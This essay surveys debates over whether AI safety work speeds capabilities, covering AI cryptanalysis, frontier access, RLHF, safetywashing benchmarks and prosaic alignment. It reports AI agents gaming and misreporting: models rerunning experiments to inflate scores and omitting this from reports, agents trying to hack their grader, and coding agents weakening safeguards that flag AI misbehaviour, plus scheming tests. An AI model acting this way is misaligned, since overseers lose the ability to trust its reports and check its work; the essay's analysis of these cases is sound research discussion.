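Sandberg had used post-quantum cryptography as a clear example of differential development, because engineers were preparing it before quantum computers could break older encryption. Post-quantum cryptography turned out to protect against a threat from AI too. But much of the internet still relied on the older encryption when the AI companies found the weaknesses. In the small model, safety arrives when people have installed the protection, which can be years after somebody invents it.

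The argument for a pause is that every advance in code-breaking is itself a dangerous capability. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause would give organisations more time to switch to safer encryption before anyone could use such an advance against them.

Anthropic and OpenAI answer that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographers trust a system only after it has survived repeated attempts to break it. They add that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The discovery did lead both companies to protect their own systems sooner, moving the planned switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

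Each argument is stronger at a different stage. The first discovery helped defenders a great deal because it led to a public warning. Once everyone has been told to switch, a more detailed attack adds little to the warning but gives a thief more to steal. The companies have acted on something like this reasoning by refusing to publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But a pause on all cryptography research would go too far, because somebody has to keep testing the post-quantum replacements, and it is much better to find a serious flaw before the whole internet depends on them.

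It also matters who chooses the order. VandeHei calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking", but also describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime. The agency protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so it could have reasons to want attack research to continue in secret. Outsiders can't check whether its choices favour defence. Buterin's version is meant to avoid this kind of concentrated power.

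### Can developers choose what a general model learns?

Moonshot's experience supports the objection that developers can't choose which capabilities a general AI has. Maier concludes that hacking ability emerges from broad training data and that removing security material has only a limited effect. In learning to repair software, a model also learns a lot about how to attack it. Sandberg likewise thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad.

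Supporters can reply that companies can make this choice after training a general model, by deciding who may use it, which requests to block and what research to give it. Anthropic did this when it restricted access to Mythos and blocked work on breaking encryption. A company could also assign more of its AI agents to safety research, in line with Cotton-Barratt's argument, without making a model that is only good at that.

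These controls work only while the company keeps the weights to itself and others lack a comparable model. Martin cites an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the abilities of today's best closed models will probably be available in open models in 2027. Restricting access therefore delays wider access by months. That may be enough time to repair important software if people start at once, but it is probably too short for protection that depends on a new law or treaty.

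### Defensive tools with offensive uses

People also disagree about which technologies are defensive. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which would have protected Americans from attack. Critics feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help a government attack others if it vaccinates its own people before releasing a disease. Forethought's favoured tools have similar problems. A forecasting system could help a general choose the best moment to invade, and a negotiating system could help a powerful country exploit a weaker one.

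Experts have badly misjudged technologies. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is well enough defined to be a useful category. He recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reassessing whether a project is protective. Sandberg is more optimistic about technologies with simple, direct effects. A seat belt reduces the danger of a crash and does little else. The effects of a tool that works through several steps, or through other people's decisions, are much harder to predict. By this standard, software that checks and repairs a hospital's computers is a safer choice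 than a system that advises governments on strategy.

Sandberg also sees an advantage in having many funders. A ban on a dangerous technology can fail if one developer ignores it, but a protective technology needs only one funder to recognise its value. If nine out of ten foundations wrongly reject a good project, the tenth can still fund it. However, one foundation can also fund a harmful project that it mistakes for a protective one, even if the other nine rightly reject it.

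## Does safety research need the most capable models?

If researchers can do good safety work only with the most capable models, someone careful has to have those models. Anthropic gives this as a main reason for building them. The argument combines two claims. One is that researchers need to study frontier models, because weaker models may not behave like the ones that will be dangerous. The other is that researchers need frontier models to do part of the research for them, and perhaps eventually most of it.

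Someone can accept either claim without the other, and the two imply different needs. A researcher who wants to study a model may need it for only a few weeks, and its owner could lend it. A safety team that uses models as workers needs many copies running every day and the computing power to run them.

### When studying models pays off

The first claim is based on the need to prevent an AI takeover, which requires researchers to align systems that equal or surpass people in many fields. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that researchers who study weaker systems often can't tell whether their results will hold for stronger ones.

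Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment research.

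If he is right, the value of a slowdown depends on when it happens. Suppose 500 safety researchers have two years before AI becomes dangerous, and models pass through an early stage and a late stage in that time. Suppose also that the researchers learn a tenth as much from a year of work on early models as from a year on late ones.

| Time on early models | Time on late models | Useful work, in researcher-years |
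|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 50 + 500 = 550 |
| 6 months | 18 months | 25 + 750 = 775 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 25 + 250 = 275 |

The second row resembles Bostrom's advice to move fast at first and then wait. In the third, developers hurry through the early stage but fail to slow down afterward. Researchers then get half as much useful work done as in the first row, so hurrying helps only if developers slow down later.

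Early models were more useful for safety research than the comparison with bacteria suggests. Researchers invented reinforcement learning from human feedback years before 2023, and companies still use it. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers expect the technique to work only up to a certain level of capability, which gives Amodei's side some support.

A more serious difficulty is that a developer could use the same argument every year. Next year's models will probably teach researchers more than this year's, so slowing down can always seem premature. Amodei can reply that current models already deceive people and carry out attacks nobody asked for, so researchers can now study these failures directly. But if MIRI is right that a model able to take over may behave differently than weaker ones, researchers would learn the most from a model they can't safely study.

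### Half the time at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that alignment research may depend on progress in AI, but they deny that this is a good reason to race. By racing, they mean letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about development. This is part of their wider argument that racing isn't in anyone's interest. They write mainly about countries, but their reasoning also applies to companies.

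Suppose racing doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to learn from each model and use it in their work before a better one replaces it. If 500 safety researchers have 6 months at one level of capability instead of 12, they do 250 researcher-years of work instead of 500. To get as much done as they would have without racing, each researcher would have to become twice as productive.

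Better AI tools can't supply that doubling, because a model at a given level helps researchers equally whether development is fast or slow. If it triples everyone's output, the slower developer gets the equivalent of 1,500 researcher-years and the racing developer gets 750. Racing would have to make up the difference another way, such as by bringing in money to hire more safety researchers or buy them more computing power.

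Some hiring of this kind happens. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that safety and alignment work at OpenAI, measured in work-weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. That was the largest absolute increase among the research areas OpenAI tracked, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to pull people towards capabilities. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. But if the pace doubled, a 77% increase would still leave each level with about 11% less safety work than before, since 1.77 × ½ is about 0.89.

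Halving the time researchers have may reduce what they learn by less than half, because they often make the easiest discoveries first. If what they learn grows with the square root of the work they do, they would learn 71% as much in 250 researcher-years as in 500. Racing still leaves them knowing less at each level, but the tradeoff is better than it would be if knowledge grew in proportion to work.

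Racing also looks better to someone who measures progress by date. In 12 months, the racing developer gets through two levels. If the second model makes researchers three times as productive as the first, they do 250 + 750 = 1,000 researcher-years of work, compared with 500 at the slower developer. Which measure matters depends on the source of the danger. If the danger is the developer's own next model, racing brings it sooner, and the developer will have done less safety work at each level before reaching it. If a careless rival will build a dangerous system on the same date whatever anyone else does, a careful developer has good reason to want better tools before then.

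Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue from a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it stays within the range of capability it can handle. Tests and forecasts can show that it is about to leave that range, but this helps little if competition prevents it from stopping. Much safety research consists of such tests and forecasts, so racing makes that research less valuable.

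This goes a little too far, because some warnings lead to repairs. After METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, OpenAI monitored more of its training runs while continuing to develop frontier models. Finding a repairable fault is useful even in a race, provided someone has time to repair it. But if testing shows that nobody knows how to make the next model safe, the result is useful only if the developer can stop.

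After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research, according to the promise quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Its safety researchers can use the model during that time. For 500 researchers, this head start amounts to about 19 researcher-years, far less than the 250 they lose at each level when the pace doubles. Häggström finds the offer absurdly inadequate. Anthropic calls it an experiment and a first small step, and it establishes the useful principle that safety researchers should get each new model first.

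### What outsiders can study

Most of the models in Amodei's "gold mine" are for sale, so even if safety research needs frontier models, safety researchers don't necessarily have to build them, as long as somebody else does. To justify building frontier models for safety research, a company has to offer researchers something they can't buy.

In 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that insiders may have stronger models, more computing power, better equipment for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators. Companies have since begun to host embedded evaluators, and outsiders now have several kinds of access, each with different limits.

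| Access | What a safety researcher can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use of a released model | Set it long tasks, look for bad behaviour and compare it with rival models | Its weights, its training and any unreleased model |
| Open weights | Examine the model's inner workings, retrain it and remove its safeguards | Behaviour that appears only in stronger models |
| Embedded evaluation | Study some internal models, monitoring or training, on terms agreed with the company | Whatever the company withholds, and control over training |
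| A job on a company's safety team | Test unreleased models and try to change how the company trains them | Other companies' unreleased models, and often the freedom to publish |

Open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months when it released its V4 model in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The same gap matters more as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month gap represents as much progress as a one-year gap did before.

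Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can look inside it. Someone who only pays to use a model can't do much about either. But outsiders have recently made important discoveries.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested frontier models for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. They found behaviour consistent with scheming in several models. An outside group could have run tests like these on released models. OpenAI and Apollo also tried an early method for reducing scheming, which required a company that could retrain its own models.

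Epoch AI needed only released models for a study that caught two of them exaggerating their results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better training method. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The records show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

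The attack on Hugging Face differed because it began inside OpenAI during development. Amodei describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Outsiders could investigate afterwards, but they couldn't have studied these agents beforehand without OpenAI's help. Even with the finished model, a small research group might not have seen the behaviour, because it involved a swarm of agents working together.

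The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring were in the company's procedures, so METR needed inside access to find them.

Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about how released models behave, but they need a company's cooperation to find out what happens before release. Whoever controls the training also has to make many of the fixes. This is a good reason for careful people to have access to every frontier company, but a weaker reason to found another one, because its staff would see only their own training runs.

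Supporters of building can reply that a careful company can give outsiders access and put pressure on its rivals to do the same. Without such access, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting this about Anthropic's own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A law could require every company to give access, even if none volunteered it.

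### AI as a safety researcher

The second claim is that safety researchers need frontier models to do much of the research. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use it to align stronger systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024 and reportedly broke its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the project. But in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the automated AI researcher it is building could also work on safety and alignment.

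Epoch AI's test measured how close models were to doing a whole research project. Owen and Bye compared the methods the models invented with a human method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at similar running times the part that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 found nothing that worked.

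The paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so they didn't need to invent its method, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly rebuilding the method, without citing a source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with a new idea and implementing a known one.

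*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a July 2026 study, included case studies in which agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

OpenAI's November figures cover smaller pieces of research. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, its agents succeeded without human help 13% of the time in March and 35% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Part of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, rather than from better models. OpenAI's staff still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". In the examples they discussed, they credited people with the ideas behind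 GPT-6 Astra, but said agents had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

None of these measurements tests safety research directly. Epoch AI's task was a capabilities problem, and the agents failed at it even though it had a clear score. If safety research is harder to score, as Cotton-Barratt argues, open-ended safety research is probably even harder for current models. But safety research also includes plenty of engineering, such as building tests and running experiments, and agents are already useful for much of that.

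If half the time on a safety project goes to engineering and half to choosing questions and judging results, agents that did the engineering instantly would halve the project's length. That is a large gain, but better engineering agents couldn't shorten the project any further. People would also have to check the agents' work, which would use up some of the time saved. Owen and Bye had to check every result because the models' reports were misleading.

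Checking matters even more in safety research, because the agent may be helping to design restraints on itself or its successors. EconoTimes also reports an October disclosure by OpenAI that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A company that relied on such agents for safety research could end up with weaker safeguards and a false report that they had improved. It could have other models check the work, but someone would then have to check whether those models were reliable.

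These limits may not last. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, also warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A safety plan that depends on automated researchers may therefore become realistic before anyone has a good way to test whether it works.

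If safety researchers need the most capable models to do their work, insiders will have a larger advantage than they have in studying models. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at customer prices. An outside group of 20 researchers working 250 days a year would need $12 million a year to match that. It would need $115 million a year to match OpenAI's 90th percentile, which was $23,000 a day. A well-funded nonprofit could afford the first sum but probably not the second, and neither would buy access to unreleased models.

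Supporters of a slowdown disagree about how much time these workers could save. Amodei hopes one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, even after allowing for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI. They disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable. If a year of automated research cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, but Lifland would still consider the risk far too high.

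## Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Safety research can also make models more capable, whichever models researchers study. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call this a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. It occurs when someone tries to raise a model's safety score and also makes the model more capable in general.

### How the side effect arises

Sometimes a safety method makes a model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness. A researcher can reduce a model's false statements by improving its knowledge, which is ordinary capabilities research. The researcher could instead teach it to assert only what it believes and to judge how likely it is to be right. Either approach can raise a truthfulness score, but the second adds much less to the model's general ability.

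A safety method can also speed up the field without making any model cleverer, because obedient models sell better. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against AI companies, makes this point in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. Ellen also thinks that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. If safety work reassures these people, they may move faster than if they had stayed worried. Hendrycks and Mazeika agreed that the field should guard against a false sense of security, but in 2022 they pointed out that many companies had no credible safety effort that could reassure anyone.

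### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because safety researchers helped to invent it and it ended up in ChatGPT.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to solve a safety problem. Programmers can't write exact rules for most of what they want from an AI, and an AI that pursues a badly written rule may do something harmful. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

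Developers later adapted the method to language models:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means 73%.
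4. The language model answers many more requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from the version in step 1, since it might otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Before a model is trained to follow instructions, it may reply to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Afterwards it usually answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights.

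OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method and released it in November 2022. Within months, Microsoft had committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI and Google was hurrying to release a rival.

### The argument over its net effect

Christiano defended the work in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. But the more ambitious methods he wanted to try also needed models that could learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so he argued that someone had to get the simple version working first.

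He also thought the side effect was small. Imitating good answers, as in step 1, worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and companies would have developed the rest themselves once it became valuable. More generally, he expected safety researchers to contribute little to capabilities, because there are few of them and they aren't trying to advance them. For example, if safety work is 6% of a company's research and advances capabilities a third as effectively as the other 94%, it supplies about 2% of the progress, or roughly a week's worth each year.

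Finally, Christiano argued that a delay would have been worth less than it seemed, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster when they noticed their mistake. If, for example, ChatGPT had arrived a year later and the industry had then made up eight of the twelve months, the net delay would have been four months. Christiano also thought this extra time would have come when models were still too weak for the most useful safety research.

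Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF had been crucial to ChatGPT, which had drawn enormous investment into AI and pushed Google to race. Christiano answered that comparisons of OpenAI's models with and without RLHF showed only a modest difference. He gave more credit to the chat format and public access.

Christiano is probably right that somebody would have built a popular chatbot without this research, so its critics can't blame it for the whole boom. But his estimate of the average side effect is a poor guide to a case like this one. If one safety method in fifty makes a product popular, the field could have sped up AI considerably even if the other forty-nine were harmless. The four lost months in the example also matter more to people who rely on laws and treaties, since legislators could have used that time even if researchers couldn't.

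### What to ask of a paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to report both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes results on ordinary tests of ability. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model meets something unlike its training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a more accurate classifier. But some methods improve detection at the same level of accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would count only these as clear safety progress.

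They also provide a questionnaire for authors. Its questions about the balance between safety and capabilities are, in substance:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
- How might it hasten general capabilities or bring extreme risks closer?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
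- Do more intelligent or better educated people tend to be better at the skill in question?
- Does it make AI safer by making it more capable, or at the same time?

RLHF for chatbots does badly on the fourth question because it makes models more helpful and better at following instructions. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that people prefer smarter models, so training on preferences for summaries or code can amount to training for intelligence. They would rather train models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

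However, the second measurement would have missed the problem, because a test of ability can't show that a model has become much easier to sell. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 a set of exams in 2023, the model averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, which suggests that RLHF had almost no effect on general ability.

Some researchers say they have to advance capabilities to study certain long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied without doing so, and that safety researchers can wait for others to improve the models. That advice was easy to follow in 2022, but it is harder for a safety team that wants AI agents to do its research, because nobody else is likely to build agents specialised for safety work.

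### Safetywashing and how to detect it

A company could train a larger model, find that it scores better on a "safety" benchmark and advertise the result as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, and it shows how to tell which benchmarks make the practice possible.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation across the twelve tests, so models good at one test were usually good at the others. They used each model's value on this combination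 as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Next, they gave the same models a safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rankings. It is 100% if the models come in the same order on both, about zero if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models:

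| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | Rank on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. It is 80% for benchmark X, which mostly tracks capability, and −30% for benchmark Y, which measures something else.

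Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. They found high correlations for two popular tests of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which AI models grade conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Scores on both tests also rose with the computing power used in training, with correlations of 79.8% and 61.5%.

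Scores on tests of moral knowledge and common misconceptions also correlated closely with capability. Scores on tests of flattery and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, mostly did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, safety scores correlated strongly and negatively with capability, because more capable models know more dangerous facts. Ren and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably predict from argument alone which benchmarks will correlate with capability, so researchers have to measure the correlation.

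For comparison, the paper notes that two capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. This comparison slightly overstates how much the alignment tests resemble capability tests, because a single test usually correlates better with a combined score than with another single test. If the capability score explains 71% of the variation in the tests behind it, a typical test correlates with the score at about 84%, the square root of 0.71. MT-Bench comes close to that, but Chatbot Arena falls well short, so it apparently measures a good deal besides capability.

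The 40% cutoff is also imprecise. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 70%. And as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

The models are now old. Most were small open models from 2023 and early 2024, and none could work for hours as an agent. Some later results are similar. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed newer models' benchmark scores and again found one dominant factor for general capability. The same year, *The MASK Benchmark*, by a team that included Ren and Hendrycks, separated honesty from accuracy by checking whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. This supports the idea that researchers can design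 a safety test that doesn't just track capability, but the evidence comes from some of the same people and covers only honesty.

Even an up-to-date correlation would describe a benchmark, not the effect of a particular research project. One safety team could improve a model's MT-Bench score without making the model more capable. Another could make a model more resistant to jailbreaks and so win over a bank that had been afraid to use it.

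### The dispute of autumn 2026

Prosaic alignment is alignment research on present-day models and training methods, rather than theory for future systems of another kind. The name comes from an essay Christiano published in November 2016. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisited the essay on its tenth anniversary. Christiano argued that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. They wouldn't know how to align it, and building it wouldn't necessarily teach them how, so he thought researchers should start working on how to align such a system right away.

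Ten years later, the most capable systems descend from the methods he had in mind, and critics think the research on aligning them may do more harm than good. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sums up their argument. Companies can't sell a model that misbehaves too much, so prosaic alignment removes an obstacle to releasing it. If the methods then fail on superintelligence, the research has sped up the companies without making anyone safer in the end. It also prevents some of the smaller disasters that might have persuaded people to stop.

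*Why I support prosaic alignment* (Halberstadt, 2026) accepts much of this, including that today's methods probably won't carry over to a superintelligence that has improved itself. Halberstadt hopes they won't have to. AI aligned only by prosaic methods has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, without causing much harm. If there is no pause, Halberstadt thinks people will survive only because somebody asks a later model to "solve alignment, make no mistakes" and it does a decent job. Prosaic alignment would have to keep models trustworthy for perhaps two more generations.

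The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A computer could check every step of the proof, so mathematicians didn't need to trust the AI that wrote it. Nobody has a similar way to check a claim that a new training method will make superintelligence safe. Halberstadt partly anticipates this problem by asking theorists to break alignment down into precise mathematical questions that AI could answer. If they can't, people will have to rely on the model's judgement and honesty, which are hard to verify.

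The two sides also disagree about what companies would do without good alignment methods. Critics think companies would have to slow down. Halberstadt thinks too much money is at stake for that, and that companies would instead use crude fixes that seem to work until a model meets an unfamiliar situation and fails disastrously. A commenter, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked what would follow if prosaic alignment already consisted of such fixes. Halberstadt replied that the argument would fail if all methods were equally good, but that some are plainly better, and that making models 99% safe instead of 90% is worthwhile.

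That improvement would cut failures from 100 to 10 in every thousand tasks. But if people trusted the safer model with ten times as many tasks, failures would return to 100. More reliable models reduce the danger only if people don't give them proportionately more to do, or if the remaining failures are less serious.

Recent events give each side some support. OpenAI kept developing frontier models after the Hugging Face attack, as Halberstadt would expect. But the attack helped get outside evaluators into the company, so visible failures can change what companies do. Better alignment would have spared the victims, though a critic could reasonably say it would also have hidden the problem. Anyone who wants researchers to leave such failures unfixed has to accept responsibility for some of the harm.

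The dispute is part of a wider argument about "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), Scott Alexander's term for the view that companies should stop even if others won't, and that worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander wants a global pause but doubts it will happen, so he also wants companies full of people who care about alignment. Mowshowitz agrees that this is Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks a reasonable campaign for people to stop would probably help even without a pause, and he respects those who believe alignment is close to hopeless in a race.

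Someone can also think that current methods work fairly well and still worry about future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a public version of a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones. If more people held both views, prosaic alignment would provide less false reassurance.

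In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) revised their statements in response to each other and came to agree on many points. Commenting on Halberstadt's essay, Herd wrote that alignment research interferes only a little with efforts to slow AI down, and that each could save the world in circumstances where the other fails. This argument is persuasive when applied to independent researchers, whose work companies can ignore, but less so when applied to alignment teams inside the companies, where managers have strong reasons to choose the work that gets the next model out sooner.

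### Whether to publish interpretability results

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a neural network. They might one day be able to detect when a model is lying, but understanding how a network works may also help people build a more capable one.

Safety research has already sped up capabilities on a small scale. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a language model that detect a repeated sequence and predict that it will continue as it did before. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on this ability to learn why a rival type of network was worse at language. They then designed a new version, described in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, that nearly matched the standard design.

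In 2023, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that researchers should keep their findings private if they came to understand AI well enough to advance the frontier. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a compromise in which researchers would publish most work widely but first show anything with obvious uses for capabilities to a few trusted people.

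Independent researchers can't check or build on results that are kept secret. Secrecy may also fail to keep the results from the people most able to misuse them. Ellen points out that research on dangerous capabilities inside an AI company can inspire colleagues there to build new ones. An interpretability team that shares its findings only within a frontier company withholds them from academics and smaller rivals while still sharing them with some of the world's best capabilities researchers.

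Hobbhahn and Chan's compromise therefore makes most sense for people outside the companies. Whether it makes sense also depends on the particular result. A method for detecting lies is useful to every safety team and little help in training a stronger model. An explanation of why one network learns faster than another is more useful for training stronger models than for safety work, and its discoverer can't take it back once it's published.

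### Choosing a research topic

No kind of safety research is free of side effects, but some have much smaller ones than others. These are rough judgements:

| Research | Effect on a model's abilities | Other ways it could speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's preferences | Small on exams, large on usefulness | Makes products much easier to sell |
| Stopping agents from cheating | Often large, because the agent has to do the task properly | Makes agents better at AI research |
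| Monitoring for unusual behaviour | Very small | Lets companies give agents more freedom |
| Tests for deception or dangerous abilities | Very small | Can reassure people if a model passes |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | None, or a slight loss | Makes it easier to justify releasing a model's weights |
| Interpretability | Usually small, occasionally large | Helps engineers find faults in training |

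The second row has become more important as AI has taken over more research. The two agents in Epoch AI's test did not admit their failures. An agent that did would be safer to work with and would also waste less of a capabilities researcher's time, so a company has good commercial reasons to fix the problem itself.

Researchers can measure the direct effect fairly well by testing a model before and after they apply a method. They can't measure the commercial effect in a laboratory, and the exam results for GPT-4 show that ability tests can badly mislead them about it. Nobody has a good way to measure reassurance. Someone who finds no direct effect can rule out one kind of harm but should stay unsure about the total harm.

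If a company would pay for a piece of safety research even if it cared only about profit, an extra researcher probably just makes that work happen sooner, which limits both the harm and the good. Halberstadt expects an engineer who doesn't care about extinction to choose work that helps release the current model, and urges people who do care to study problems that could matter for much more powerful models. For example, a test for whether a model would sabotage its successor does little to attract customers today, so it is less likely to speed up the industry and less likely to get done without someone who worries about sabotage.

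## Does a safety-minded developer calm the race or intensify it?

A new frontier company affects the pace of AI far more than a safety researcher does. It gives the existing companies another rival, which may make them hurry. But if its leaders are unusually careful, they may also show the others that a company can take more care without falling behind. Whether the new company calms or intensifies the race depends on how its rivals respond, which researchers have studied with game theory.

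### A race between equally careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

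If μ is large, ability usually decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

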